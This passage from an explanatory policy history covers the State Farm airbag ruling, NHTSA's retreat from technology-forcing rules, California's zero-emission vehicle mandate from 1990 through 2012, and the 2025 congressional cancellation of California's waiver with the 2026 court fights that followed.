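In *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983), Justice White wrote for the Supreme Court that the repeal was unlawful. All nine justices agreed that NHTSA should have considered requiring airbags alone, because if detachable belts were the problem, the obvious remedy was to stop accepting them as a way to comply.

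Five justices also faulted the agency's reasoning about the belts. NHTSA had found that 84% of people used the automatic belts in Volkswagen Rabbits, compared with 34% for manual belts. The agency objected that buyers of these cars were unusual and that an interlock kept the belts fastened. The second objection was weakened by evidence from General Motors' 1980 Chevettes, where 70% of people still used the automatic belts after the company removed the interlock. The majority left the value of these surveys to NHTSA's judgment, but faulted the agency for ignoring inertia. People must fasten a manual belt on every trip, whereas an automatic belt keeps working until someone detaches it.

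Under the decision, an agency that repeals a rule has to do the following:

- It must meet the same legal test as when it adopts one, which forbids "arbitrary and capricious" decisions. The carmakers had argued for the more lenient treatment that courts give an agency that never regulated.
- It must examine the relevant data and explain how the facts led to its choice.
- It must consider obvious alternatives within the existing rule, though not every conceivable policy.
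- If it relies on uncertainty, it must explain the available evidence and, as a rule, why it is repealing before looking for more.
- It must give its reasons when it decides, because courts will not accept reasons that its lawyers supply later.

An agency that meets these requirements can still repeal a rule, even if circumstances have not changed. Justice William Rehnquist, writing for four justices, said the election of a new president is a "perfectly reasonable basis" for reassessing a rule's costs and benefits, within the limits set by Congress. White also said that NHTSA could have suspended or delayed the requirement while it studied an airbag mandate. Congress can repeal a rule without giving reasons.

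The decision does little to protect unfinished rules. Mashaw and Harfst point out that many proposals from the Carter administration were still pending in 1981, so Reagan's appointees could simply drop them. An agency can also study a proposal indefinitely. When NHTSA staff proposed a child-resistant hook costing one dollar, the administrator kept sending the proposal back and asking for one at 97 cents.

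Someone with a legal right to sue must also be willing to defend the rule. The insurers had that right in 1983. But when the consumer group Public Citizen challenged a tire-pressure rule as too weak, the D.C. Circuit dismissed the case in 2008 because the group could not show that its members faced a sufficiently definite harm.

### The 1984 compromise and the 1991 statute

The Supreme Court sent the matter back to NHTSA without setting a new deadline. According to a Justice Department brief, Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole restored the requirement in 1984, with a four-year phase-in starting September 1, 1986. This start date was five years later than Adams had planned. Her rule would lapse if, by April 1989, states with two-thirds of the US population had passed seat belt laws that met federal conditions.

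This clause gave carmakers a reason to support belt laws. Many states passed them, starting with New York in 1984, but too few met the clause's conditions, so the passive restraint rule stayed. Unlike an ordinary suspension clause, this one let the rule lapse only if another measure protected the same people. By 2010 about 85% of front-seat occupants wore belts, according to *Motor Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 review. Belt laws burden drivers directly, as the interlock did, yet they lasted. One likely reason is that an unbelted driver risks a fine but can still start the car.

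In 1991, after two decades of dispute, Congress ordered NHTSA to require driver and front-passenger airbags in 95% of new cars by the 1997 model year and in all new cars after that. Carmakers already planned to install both airbags in 90% of passenger vehicles by the 1995 model year, so the statute mostly made their plans compulsory.

### Lives saved and the deaths of children

An airbag inflates with enough force to kill someone very close to it. Experts advised keeping at least ten inches away, but small children often sat or moved closer to the dashboard, and short adults sat close to the steering wheel. The danger was known by 1972, when the court in the Chrysler case noted that Eaton, an airbag developer, expected soon to solve the problem of a child standing near the dashboard.

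By the time of congressional hearings in 1997, NHTSA had linked airbags to 52 deaths, including those of 32 infants and children. By May 2000 it had identified 158 deaths: 92 children, 60 drivers and six adult passengers. Carmakers said the standard forced them to make airbags too powerful. NHTSA replied that they had known of the risk for decades and had been free to design gentler systems. Both claims can be true, since a standard can permit a safer design without giving carmakers a reason to develop it. The original test used only a dummy the size of an average man, so it could not reveal the danger to children. In 1998 Congress ordered NHTSA to require airbags that also protect smaller people, and the agency added dummies of other sizes to its tests.

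The benefits were much larger than the harm, though smaller than NHTSA had predicted. In 1980 the agency expected passive restraints to save 9,000 more lives a year once every car had them. It later estimated that airbags saved 2,473 lives in 2002 and seat belts saved 14,570. Airbags fell short partly because some older cars still lacked them, but probably more because far more people were wearing belts, which left fewer deaths for airbags to prevent.

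### How the safety agency stopped forcing technology

Mashaw and Harfst argue that NHTSA learned from such conflicts to avoid them. The agency lost six of the ten court cases over its rules between 1968 and 1978, including one about antilock brakes for trucks. In that case the judges wanted more evidence from vehicles already using the brakes before NHTSA could require them, which left American manufacturers with little reason to build them. One company's output fell from about 180,000 units a year to about 500 by 1984. NHTSA required antilock brakes in 1995, after Congress ordered it to revisit the issue and manufacturers in Europe and Australia supplied the missing evidence.

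From about 1974 the agency relied increasingly on recalls of defective vehicles, which courts readily upheld. When it returned to major rules between 2003 and 2013, it mostly required technology that carmakers were already installing. The clearest example is its 2007 rule on electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to prevent skids. Carmakers had put the system in 29% of 2006 models and planned to reach 71% by 2011, and 98% of existing systems met the standard. NHTSA required it in all new light vehicles by the 2012 model year, with a few exceptions. Mashaw and Harfst estimate that the industry would have reached that level between 2012 and 2015 without the rule. Such rules attract few lawsuits, and putting a life-saving device in every car even a year or two sooner has some value, but the rules do not require firms to develop new technology.

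The legal scholar Cary Coglianese disputes this history. He told Congress in 2013 that NHTSA had kept issuing many rules after its court defeats, and that the defeats had not caused recalls to rise. Mashaw and Harfst answer that the number of rules does not show how much they require. By NHTSA's figures, about 98% of the measured cost of safety standards in 2001 cars came from standards in force by 1974 or from later upgrades to two of them, on passive restraints and side impacts.

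That evidence supports their claim that ambitious new rules became rare, but does not show that the courts were the main cause. Reagan's appointees opposed new rules, and John Dingell, a powerful congressman from the Detroit area, blocked safety bills for years. NHTSA had also forced less technology in its early years than the word "retreat" suggests. Of 18 life-saving technologies it linked to its car standards, 14 were already in at least half of new cars when the relevant standard took effect. Nine of those 14 were linked to the initial standards, which Congress had told the agency to base on existing standards.

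## California's 1990 electric car quota: cut back repeatedly but kept

In September 1990 the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's vehicle emissions regulator, required large carmakers to sell zero-emission vehicles, which no major company was selling at the time. These vehicles had to make up 2% of each large carmaker's sales of cars and small trucks in the state from 1998 to 2000, 5% in 2001 and 2002, and 10% from 2003. The early quotas applied to seven companies: Chrysler, Ford, General Motors, Honda, Mazda, Nissan and Toyota. A company that fell short could use credits it had saved by selling extra electric cars in earlier years, buy credits from a competitor, or pay $5,000 for each missing car. CARB promised to review the rule every two years.

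By one account, the 2003 obligation eventually fell from about 100,000 electric cars to as few as 4,650. But CARB never repealed the program, and in 2012 it used it to set much higher targets.

### Why regulators thought the quota was feasible

*The origin of California's zero emission vehicle mandate* (Collantes and Sperling, 2008) reconstructs the decision from hearing transcripts and about 50 interviews. Sperling had joined CARB's board in 2007. Shortly before 1990, CARB's staff had concluded that battery cars had little promise, because lead-acid batteries, the kind that start ordinary cars, cost too much and stored too little energy. Early drafts of the rule therefore did not require battery cars.

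In January 1990 General Motors unveiled the Impact, a two-seat electric prototype. GM's chairman, Roger Smith, said the car could reach 60 miles per hour in eight seconds and travel 124 miles on a charge. He also said owners would have to replace the batteries about every 20,000 miles, at a cost of $1,500, and that the company was two-thirds of the way to a marketable car. Many officials and campaigners later remembered only a promise to sell electric cars by 1996.

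Don Drachand, who ran CARB's vehicle emissions division, already thought California would eventually need zero-emission cars, because the controls on gasoline cars deteriorate with age. He and his staff drove the Impact and were impressed. They judged 2% feasible for 1998, then added the 5% and 10% steps to show commitment, expecting the market to grow on its own afterward. They estimated that an electric car would cost $1,350 more than a gasoline car, or $3,500 at most, but did not study how many people would buy one. Andrew Wortman, a board member with an industry background, warned that replacing lead-acid batteries would cost owners $3,000 to $4,000 every 15 months, but nobody seconded his motion to drop the mandate.

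CARB also relied on its experience with the catalytic converter, which carmakers had once called infeasible. Collantes and Sperling think CARB underestimated how much electric cars differed from the converter in cost, technical difficulty and market acceptance. Almost any new car in 1975 came with a converter, but buyers in 1998 could choose a gasoline car instead of an electric one.

The carmakers opposed the quota only mildly at first, because it was a small part of a large package and stricter limits on gasoline cars would take effect sooner. Managers at General Motors also expected to negotiate the percentages down at the reviews held every two years. The review clause made the rule easier to adopt, but it also gave companies an early reason to doubt that the rule would last.

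### What the battery experts found

In 1995 CARB hired four battery experts to assess whether the 1998 quota was realistic. CARB's *Resolution 96-12* (1996) quotes their main findings. Improved lead-acid batteries would be ready in 1998, but carmakers believed the batteries' limited range would keep sales below the quota. Advanced batteries could reach commercial production in 2000 or 2001 if nothing went wrong. Battery makers would not build factories for 10,000 to 40,000 packs a year until carmakers promised to buy the packs, and a factory would then take about two years to reach volume production. To have advanced batteries for 1998, carmakers would have had to order them by about 1996, before anyone had tested them properly in fleets.

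The panel assessed batteries, and its statement about sales reported the carmakers' opinion. CARB's *Notice of Public Hearing to Consider Amendments to the Zero-Emission Vehicle Requirements* (1996) records conflicting estimates of demand. The carmakers' research put the market for electric cars with 1998 technology at less than 1% of sales, while a study from the University of California, Davis found enough buyers for both the 2% and 5% quotas. The evidence on supply was less disputed. A National Academies review of the federal battery program also concluded that 1998 "was not a realistic date".

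In June 2000, a second panel's report, *Advanced Batteries for Electric Vehicles* (Anderman, Kalhammer and MacArthur, 2000), found that nickel-metal hydride batteries, the most mature of the advanced types, might last as long as the car. But at the volumes needed for 2003, a pack would cost carmakers $9,500 to $13,000. Even at more than 100,000 packs a year, it would cost $7,000 to $9,000.

| Measure | What CARB expected or required | What happened |
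|---|---|---|
| Cost | $1,350 more than a gasoline car, $3,500 at most | Advanced batteries cost $7,000 to $9,000 too much for electric cars to match the lifetime cost of gasoline cars |
| Range | 124 miles, as General Motors said of the Impact | About 75 to 100 miles for a typical four- or five-seat car with nickel-metal hydride batteries |
| Volume | About 50,000 cars in 2001 alone | About 4,100 battery cars released in California in total by 2002 |

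### The bargain of 1996

In March 1996 CARB dropped the quotas for 1998 to 2002 and kept the 10% quota for 2003. In its *Final Statement of Reasons for Rulemaking* (1996), the agency admitted that nobody could know whether enough buyers would appear in 1998. It feared that selling many short-range cars would disappoint customers and set the program back by far more than five years. In 1973 the D.C. Circuit had similarly weighed the harm of delaying a rule needlessly against the harm of enforcing it too soon, and had favored giving carmakers more time.

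The seven carmakers signed agreements in exchange. They promised to do the following:

- Sell cleaner gasoline cars nationwide from 2001, three years before federal law could require it.
- Put about 3,750 electric cars with advanced batteries on the road between 1998 and 2000.
- Continue battery research and show CARB their production plans for 2003.
- Pay damages for breaking the agreement, in which case CARB could also reimpose the quota on the company responsible.

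CARB calculated that the cleaner gasoline cars would make up for the lost pollution cuts by 2010. But the delay hurt companies that had prepared for the quota. CARB conceded that some electric vehicle businesses counting on the 1998 quota might fail, but said it could not use regulation to "shore up marginal businesses". Independent inventors of exhaust controls had suffered a similar loss in California in the 1960s.

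Carmakers had promised 3,750 electric cars, but extra credits for advanced batteries reduced that number to about 1,800, according to Ketchum's *Air Pollution Regulation in California and the Zero-Emission Vehicle Mandate* (2002). The carmakers placed the reduced number, and CARB's staff concluded that they had acted in good faith. Most then stopped production. Only General Motors and Honda had offered electric cars to the general public, usually on leases with low mileage limits, and no major company had offered a five-seat electric sedan.

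These choices make it hard to tell how much demand there was. A study sponsored by Toyota and General Motors concluded that the average buyer would not take an electric version of Toyota's RAV4 even for free. A survey for an electric transport coalition estimated the market at 12% to 18% of new vehicles. The sponsors of both had an interest in the result. Actual prices are more informative. In 2002 the electric RAV4 cost $42,500 and the gasoline version $17,035, although grants could cover up to $12,000 of the difference.

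### How credits reduced 100,000 cars to 4,650

The 10% quota for 2003 stayed in the rule, but CARB changed what counted toward it. In 1998 it began giving partial credit for extremely clean gasoline cars, which large manufacturers could use for up to six of the ten percentage points. In January 2001 it let them meet half of the remaining four points with other advanced cars, such as gasoline-electric hybrids and fuel cell cars running on methanol. Fuel cells make electricity from fuel without burning it, and cars that ran them on hydrogen counted as fully zero-emission.

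The large carmakers together sold about a million vehicles a year in California, so the 10% quota required 100,000 credits. The minimum number of electric cars can be worked out as follows:

1. Clean gasoline cars could cover six percentage points, or 60,000 credits, leaving 40,000.
2. Hybrids and similar cars could cover half of the rest, leaving 20,000.
3. A full-size electric car earned several credits, about four according to Ketchum's figures, so 20,000 ÷ 4 = 5,000 cars.

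Ketchum gives a more exact figure of 4,650. The headline quota was still 10%, and CARB scheduled it to rise to 16% by 2018, but the minimum number of full-size electric cars had fallen by about 95%.

Companies could also build small, slow "neighborhood" electric cars, which each earned fewer credits. The industry would have needed up to 15,450 of them, but DaimlerChrysler could make one for $6,000 to $7,000. The $5,000 penalty was probably less than a company would lose on a full-size electric car. Ketchum still expected the carmakers to comply, because paying the penalty would have brought bad publicity.

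### The 2002 injunction

In January 2002 General Motors, DaimlerChrysler and several California dealers sued CARB in federal court. A judge had dismissed an earlier suit by General Motors as premature, according to *Car Companies Team Up to Fight State's ZEV Rule*. The new suit relied on the Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975, which preempts state rules "related to fuel economy standards". CARB's *Description of Litigation Involving the Zero Emission Vehicle Regulation* explains that the companies attacked the credits for gasoline hybrids. Accepting hybrids had made the quota easier to meet, but it also gave the companies a stronger legal argument. California's Clean Air Act waiver lets the state regulate emissions, but hybrids are cleaner partly because they use less gasoline, so the companies could present the credits as a fuel economy rule.

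Work Truck's *Automakers Win Ruling on California Emissions Rule* (2002) reported that Judge Robert Coyle granted a preliminary injunction on June 11, 2002, stopping CARB from enforcing the quota until the court decided the case. The injunction covered the 2003 and 2004 model years. That October, the Bush administration sided with the carmakers on appeal, according to Automotive Fleet (2002). The court blocked the 10% quota just before it was due to take effect because of federal preemption, not a new finding about batteries.

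The companies ended the litigation after CARB amended the rule in 2003, so the court never gave a final ruling on the hybrid credits. In December 2007 the same district court rejected a similar argument against California's greenhouse gas limits for cars. It reasoned that once a California standard has a waiver, federal officials must take it into account when they set fuel economy standards (ELR, *Central Valley Chrysler Jeep v. Goldstene*). The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) revived the fuel economy argument in a complaint against California's carbon dioxide limits and zero-emission vehicle mandates.

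### From fuel cells to the 2012 targets

The 2003 changes shifted the rule's focus from battery cars to hydrogen. The San Mateo Daily Journal reported that CARB proposed requiring 250 fuel cell vehicles by 2008, along with 22,000 hybrids by 2005 and 117,500 by 2009. Carmakers were already selling hybrids, so most of the near-term requirement no longer forced new technology. A panel of experts would review progress on fuel cells and batteries before the next stage.

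In 2008 CARB amended the program again and told its staff to redesign it for model years 2015 and later. CARB's *California Light-Duty Motor Vehicle Emission Control Timeline* lists the new rules under 2009 and describes their aim as putting up to 65,000 cleaner vehicles on the road by 2012.

The 2012 revision was the first to raise the requirement substantially. According to ICCT's *CARB Staff Proposed Modifications to the Zero Emission Vehicle Program* (2021), CARB staff proposed only minor changes up to 2017 but much larger numbers of cars from 2018. The quota would rise from 4.5% in 2018 to 22% in 2025. At least 16 of those 22 points had to come from cars with no tailpipe emissions, and plug-in hybrids could supply the rest.

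These percentages also referred to credits rather than cars. The policy guide *California* explains that a battery or fuel cell car with a range of 250 miles or more earned over three credits, while a plug-in hybrid with an electric range of 10 to 20 miles earned about half a credit. A company selling 100,000 vehicles in 2025 would need 22,000 credits, which it could earn with about 7,300 long-range cars at three credits each. CARB expected companies to sell a mix of vehicle types, making about 15% of new vehicles electric or plug-in hybrid. Nine other states adopted these standards. California also set a goal of 1.5 million zero-emission vehicles on its roads by 2025, counting plug-in hybrids, and reached it in 2023. In 2022 CARB raised the sales requirement to 100% by 2035.

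### Did the mandate work?

The original mandate failed to meet its goals. CARB abandoned the first two quotas before they took effect, and a court blocked the third after CARB had weakened it. Drachand's staff had expected a 10% share to create a market that needed no further regulation, but carmakers fell far short of that share in 2003.

The program's defenders argue that it kept battery research, suppliers and a legal framework alive until the technology improved. The evidence that it supported research in the 1990s is fairly good. The battery developers interviewed in 1995 all said that the rule had substantially accelerated investment. They stood to gain from the rule, but the second panel estimated that leading developers had spent more than $500 million over the next five years. Anderman and colleagues also had "little doubt" that this work had directly helped hybrid batteries. However,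 they reported that several important programs had closed, largely because sponsors no longer expected a market for electric car batteries at the projected cost and performance.

Federal policy is another possible cause of this progress. In 1991 the Department of Energy agreed to pay half the cost of a battery research program run with a consortium of American carmakers. But the National Academies found that the program's goals were set to meet California's mandate, so some of the federal effort probably resulted from the state rule.

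Consumer electronics are a stronger rival explanation. Sony began selling lithium-ion batteries for portable devices in 1991, and sales of laptops and phones paid for years of improvement. The mandate mostly put nickel-metal hydride batteries on the road, but lithium-ion batteries later made long-range electric cars practical. In 2000 the second panel found that lithium-ion car batteries typically lasted only two to four years and would cost more than nickel-metal hydride at low volumes. It thought a breakthrough in the cost of advanced batteries was unlikely for another six to eight years. China began subsidizing electric vehicles in 2009, and its factories eventually made batteries on a scale that California's early quotas could not have supported. The mandate therefore probably sped up early electric cars and hybrids, but it explains little of the later fall in lithium-ion prices.

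The case for the mandate's legal contribution is stronger. By 2012 CARB had a working credit system and a program that other states could copy, so it could raise the quota without creating a new kind of rule. New companies could also sell credits to established ones, as Tesla later did. Collantes and Sperling wrote in 2008 that a proposal like the 1990 mandate would have had little chance of adoption by then. If they were right, a full repeal in 1996 or 2003 might have been hard to undo. But California adopted ambitious climate laws in those years, so it might have created a similar program anyway.

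The amendments kept the program in place but also made its deadlines less credible. In 2002 Ketchum predicted, based on the rule's history, that CARB would probably keep relaxing it. A carmaker that drew the same conclusion had good reason to build only the minimum number of electric cars and wait for the next review.

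## California's 2035 gasoline car phase-out and the loss of its federal waiver

In August 2022 CARB adopted Advanced Clean Cars II, a rule that would have ended sales of new gasoline-only cars in California. Zero-emission vehicles had to make up 35% of each large carmaker's new cars and light trucks for model year 2026, 68% for 2030 and 100% for 2035, compared with the 10% that the 1990 quota had aimed for. In June 2025, when carmakers had barely begun selling 2026 models, Congress and President Trump cancelled the federal waiver that California needed to enforce the rule.

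### How the new quota worked

The new rule counted cars more strictly than the 2012 targets, which had given some electric cars several credits each. Under Advanced Clean Cars II each qualifying car counted once, so 35% meant 35 cars in every 100. Carmakers still had several ways to ease the requirement:

- Plug-in hybrids could fill up to a fifth of it, if they could travel about 50 miles on battery power.
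- In the early years, companies could use a limited number of credits saved under the old program or earned by selling extra electric cars ahead of schedule.
- A company with a surplus in one state that had adopted the rule could use part of it to cover a shortfall in another.
- A company that still fell short had three years to make up the difference before it faced fines of up to $20,000 per missing car.

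A company selling 100,000 vehicles in California in model year 2026 therefore needed 35,000 qualifying vehicles. Up to 7,000 could be plug-in hybrids, so at least 28,000, minus any credits, had to have no tailpipe emissions.

### Sales compared with the first target

When CARB adopted the rule, zero-emission sales were rising fast enough to make 35% look reasonable. Their share of California's new car sales, counting plug-in hybrids, grew from about 12% in 2021 to 19% in 2022 and 25% in 2023. Two more years at that pace would have brought it to about 37%. Instead it leveled off and was 26.1% in 2025, according to the Center for Jobs' *State's Progress on Zero-Emission Vehicles (ZEV) Sales* (2026).

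The share then fell sharply after a federal tax credit of up to $7,500, which many buyers had hurried to use, expired at the end of September 2025. Claims Journal's *California Hybrid Market Share Hits Record as EV Registrations Decline* (2026) reports dealers' figures, which appear to leave out plug-in hybrids. In those figures, zero-emission cars fell from 24.9% of new registrations in the third quarter of 2025 to 13.8% in the first quarter of 2026, then recovered to 17.3% in the third. The California Energy Commission's *California ZEV Sales Maintain Strong Performance in Q3* (2026) gives the official share for the third quarter of 2026 as 19.1%, with fully electric cars making up 16.3% of sales.

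Five other states had the same 35% target for model year 2026: Massachusetts, New York, Oregon, Vermont and Washington. The carmakers' trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), publishes figures for every state. In the first quarter of 2026, only Washington among these five had an electric share above 10%. (Nevada also did, but it had not adopted the rule.)

| Market and period | Electric share of new vehicles | Source |
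|---|---|---|
| California, 2025 | 26.1% | Center for Jobs |
| California, first quarter of 2026 | 15.7% | Center for Jobs |
| California, third quarter of 2026 | 19.1% | California Energy Commission |
| Washington, first quarter of 2026 | 15.2% | Alliance for Automotive Innovation |
| Massachusetts, New York, Oregon and Vermont, first quarter of 2026 | 10% or less each | Alliance for Automotive Innovation |
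| United States, first quarter of 2026 | 6.3% | Alliance for Automotive Innovation |

Counting methods differ, and the Alliance put California's first-quarter share at 17.5%, but by any of these counts 2026 sales were far below the 35% target. By then carmakers no longer had to meet the target and buyers had lost the tax credit, so the 2026 figures do not show how many electric cars companies would have sold under the rule. The 2025 figure is a fairer test, and it was nine percentage points short of 35%. Saved credits and the three-year grace period might have covered that gap for a while, but covering it for long would have been harder because the requirement rose by about eight points a year between 2026 and 2030.

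Analysts disagree about why sales leveled off. The Center for Jobs, a research group linked to California business, thinks the market had essentially reached saturation with the models on offer. UC Davis' *California Bought Every Affordable EV It Could Find* reports that the rebound in the second quarter of 2026, when gasoline prices soared, was concentrated in affordable models and in companies that had cars to sell. Both accounts suggest that a wider choice of cheaper cars would have raised sales. The rule was supposed to make companies produce such cars. After it lost its federal waiver, the number of electric models on sale nationally dropped from 164 at the end of 2025 to 154 three months later, though the loss of the tax credit may explain that drop just as well as the loss of the rule.

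### A waiver that depended on the president

California had always needed the EPA's permission to enforce its vehicle standards, and for decades this was close to routine. The State of California's *Plaintiff’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction or Stay* (2026) counts more than 75 waivers since 1967 and only one full refusal. The refusal concerned greenhouse gases, and since then waivers for greenhouse gas and zero-emission rules have changed with the party in the White House:

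- In March 2008, under George W. Bush, the EPA refused a waiver for California's first limits on greenhouse gases from cars.
- In July 2009, under Barack Obama, it granted that waiver. In January 2013 it granted another, which covered the zero-emission targets that CARB had adopted in 2012.
- In September 2019, under Donald Trump, it withdrew the parts of the 2013 waiver that covered greenhouse gases and zero-emission vehicles.
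- In March 2022, under Joe Biden, it restored them.
- In December 2024, a month before Trump returned to office, it granted the waiver for Advanced Clean Cars II. California had applied in May 2023.

Carmakers therefore had to plan their 2026 models without knowing whether California could enforce the rule. Fuel producers had challenged even the restored waiver in court, and in June 2025 the Supreme Court decided that they had the right to sue.

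The 2019 withdrawal was an agency decision, so a later administration could reverse it through the same agency, and did so within two and a half years. In early 2025 the new Trump administration chose a method that would be faster and much harder to reverse.

### How Congress cancelled the waiver

The Congressional Review Act (CRA) of 1996 lets Congress cancel a recent federal rule by simple majority. An agency must send each new rule to Congress before the rule takes effect. Members then have 60 session days to use a fast procedure that limits debate and prevents senators from blocking a vote with a filibuster. For most other bills, overcoming a filibuster takes 60 of the Senate's 100 votes.

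The CRA applies only to rules, not to orders. Broadly, a rule sets future policy, while an order settles a particular case, such as a license application. The EPA had treated California's waivers as orders since the CRA was adopted, and it repeated that view when it granted the ones now in dispute. Some opponents of the waivers agreed. Senator Mike Lee had introduced a bill to abolish them, arguing that the bill was needed because Congress could not review the waivers under the CRA.

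The cancellation went through these steps:

1. **Submission.** In February 2025 Trump and the EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, announced that the agency would send Congress three waivers as "rules". One was for Advanced Clean Cars II, and the other two covered trucks. The EPA did not explain its change of position or ask for public comment.
2. **Advice against.** The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which advises Congress on what counts as a rule, concluded that the waivers did not. It had reached the same conclusion about the 2022 waiver, reasoning that the EPA was making a final decision on one applicant's request for permission. In April the Senate parliamentarian, who interprets the chamber's procedures, agreed with the GAO.
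3. **House vote.** On May 1 the House voted 246 to 164 to cancel the waiver for Advanced Clean Cars II. Thirty-five Democrats voted in favor.
4. **A new Senate precedent.** Republican leaders did not want to overrule the parliamentarian directly. On May 21 the Senate instead decided that anything an agency submitted as a rule would qualify for the fast procedure. Senator Shelley Moore Capito had put the argument simply: "Once they submitted it to us, it's a rule."
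5. **Senate vote.** The next day the Senate cancelled the waiver by 51 votes to 44, with one Democrat, Elissa Slotkin of Michigan, in favor.
6. **Signature.** Trump signed all three resolutions on June 12, saying of California's officials that "they can't take us to court". California and ten other states sued the same day.

California's brief also contains most of what is publicly known about the steps inside the Senate. The brief is one side's account, but it relies on the Congressional Record for those steps, and there is no doubt about the central fact that the Senate changed its precedent to allow the vote.

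A cancellation under the CRA is harder to undo than an agency repeal for two reasons. First, the agency may not issue a rule that is "substantially the same" unless Congress passes a new law allowing it. A future president who wanted to restore the waiver would therefore probably need 60 votes in the Senate, although only 51 senators voted to cancel it. Nobody knows exactly how different a new waiver would have to be, because courts have hardly interpreted the phrase. Second, opponents cannot challenge Congress's reasoning in court, because Congress does not have to justify its decision the way an agency must under *State Farm*. The CRA's fixed wording also lets Congress only cancel a rule, not amend it, so a senator who thought 35% was too high but 25% was reasonable could not vote to lower the requirement to 25%.

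The cancellation also ended the 2035 schedule in the states that had copied California's rule.

### The carmakers' campaign

Shepardson (2026), in *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules*, reported that Toyota, General Motors and other carmakers lobbied Congress for relief from California's rules. General Motors also urged its office staff to contact their senators before the vote. Carmakers argued that the targets far exceeded what customers would buy and would force them to sell fewer gasoline cars. A company that cannot sell enough electric cars can still meet a percentage quota by shipping fewer gasoline ones, which reduces its sales and can raise prices.

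General Motors had changed sides before. In 2019 it joined Toyota in court to defend the first Trump administration's move against the waiver. It withdrew in November 2020, weeks after Biden won the election, and two months later announced that it aimed to stop selling cars with tailpipe emissions by 2035. These changes followed elections closely, although by 2025 demand for electric cars had also grown more slowly than the company expected. A firm whose plans depend on who is president is a weak defender of a rule that must last through several administrations.

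After the vote, carmakers, dealers, fuel producers and corn growers, whose crop is used to make the ethanol in gasoline, asked to join the states' lawsuit to defend the cancellation, according to Clearinghouse's *State of California v. United States*. An association of more than three dozen companies that promote electric vehicles asked to join on the states' side. The rule had therefore created some supporters in industry, but many of the largest companies it regulated wanted it ended.

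### The lawsuit over the 2025 cancellation

In *California v. United States*, eleven states argue that the EPA's relabeling of the waivers was a pretext, and that Congress had previously used the CRA only on federal rules that apply generally. They also claim that the cancellation violated the separation of powers and the states' constitutional rights, according to the Climate Litigation Database's summary of the complaint.

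The federal government wants the court to dismiss the whole case. The CRA states that courts may not review any "determination, finding, action, or omission" under it. The EPA relies on this wording and argues that the law allows Congress to review waivers and bars judicial review, according to Law360's *EPA Says Calif. Can't Stop Congress From Reviewing Waivers*.

The states have a good argument that the waivers were not rules, but it will be harder to show that this makes the resolutions invalid. Both houses passed the resolutions and the president signed them, as with any federal law, and courts rarely examine whether a chamber followed its own procedures. A judge could agree with the GAO that the waivers were not rules and still decide that Congress had validly cancelled them.

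Judge Haywood Gilliam heard arguments on the motion to dismiss in February 2026. In July an appeals court allowed three groups representing carmakers or dealers to join the case, and told Gilliam to reconsider requests from others. The case was still pending in November. Even if the states win, the EPA might then withdraw the waiver, as it did with an earlier one in 2019.

### The 2026 injunction

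On June 12, 2026, a year to the day after Trump signed the resolutions, the EPA announced that it had sent Congress four more California waivers:

- The 2009 waiver for the state's first greenhouse gas limits on cars.
- The 2013 waiver for the previous set of car standards, including the zero-emission targets of 2012.
- The 2022 decision that restored parts of the 2013 waiver.
- A December 2024 waiver for small engines, such as those in leaf blowers and lawnmowers.

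The second and third were especially important because they covered the older zero-emission targets that California could fall back on after losing the 2035 schedule. California sued ten days later. It argued that the EPA could not turn old orders into rules without notice or explanation, and that the state would immediately have to spend money preparing replacements for the pollution cuts it might lose. A state that misses federal air quality standards can lose highway funding.

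Guillén (2026), in *Judge mulls California challenge to Trump’s air waiver rollback*, reported that Judge Beryl Howell worried at an August hearing that agencies "could willy-nilly decide what's the final rule", but questioned whether she could hear the case. On September 2 she issued a preliminary injunction, finding that California was likely to win. According to Mindock (2026), in *A federal judge just suggested that EPA’s Zeldin may have misled Congress*, she reasoned that if the EPA had reclassified the waivers, that was its own decision, which a court could review. If it had not, the waivers were still orders, and Zeldin had mislabeled them in his reports to Congress. She wrote that the EPA was inviting her "to engage in Orwellian doublethink", and ordered it to do what it could to restore the situation as it was before June.

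California was in a stronger position here than in the 2025 case because Congress had not yet voted, so Howell could rule on the EPA's conduct without striking down a law. She also ruled against the EPA on September 11, over California rules for ships and harbor craft that the agency had sent to Congress in July. The House still planned to vote on those rules, according to *Trump administration appeals ruling blocking EPA from sending California auto emissions rules* (Shepardson, 2026). The administration appealed the first ruling on September 15.

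On November 4 the Senate majority leader, John Thune, and other Republicans asked the appeals court to overturn the ruling. They argued that Howell had usurped Congress's authority over its internal rules despite an "express statutory restriction" (Shepardson, 2026, *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling*). By then the Senate had not held the vote expected in September and had effectively run out of time to use the fast procedure. The four waivers therefore remained in force, with the appeal undecided.

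California has meanwhile turned to subsidies, which don't need a federal waiver. About 12,000 drivers had used its new rebate for first-time electric car buyers by October 2026, according to the California Energy Commission.

### A slower schedule or an earlier waiver

A slower schedule would have removed the carmakers' best argument. If CARB had set the first target at 25%, sales in 2025 would have met it. Some of the rule's supporters also doubted the timetable. Vermont's governor paused enforcement in May 2025, before the Senate voted, and Maryland had already postponed penalties. The Senate resolution would have failed by 47 to 48 if four of the 51 senators in favor had voted the other way.

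But the administration's other actions suggest that the timetable was not its main objection. On his first day back in office, Trump ordered agencies to end state emissions waivers "where appropriate". The EPA challenged the 2012 zero-emission targets in 2019 and 2026, although California's sales had passed the level those targets were expected to produce. It also sent Congress the 2009 waiver, which covered limits that carmakers had met years before. A lower target might have won over some House Democrats and made carmakers lobby less. But to save the rule, it would also have had to change the minds of several Republican senators, and there is little evidence that it would have.

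An earlier waiver would have helped carmakers plan, but it would not by itself have protected the rule from the CRA. One of the two truck waivers that Congress cancelled dated from 2023, and the EPA later sent Congress one from 2009. Their age gave them no protection because the EPA had not previously sent them to Congress, so the 60-day window had never started.

The waiver might have survived if the EPA had granted it earlier and the Biden administration had also submitted it to Congress by about the summer of 2024. Opponents would then have had to use the CRA's fast procedure while Biden could still veto the result. A submission in December would have been too late, because the CRA gives the next Congress a new window to review rules submitted near the end of a Congress. The EPA had a principled reason not to submit the waiver, since it believed that waivers were not rules, and the GAO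 agreed. Submitting one as a precaution would have weakened that position in any later dispute.

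## Electric truck and fleet rules in California

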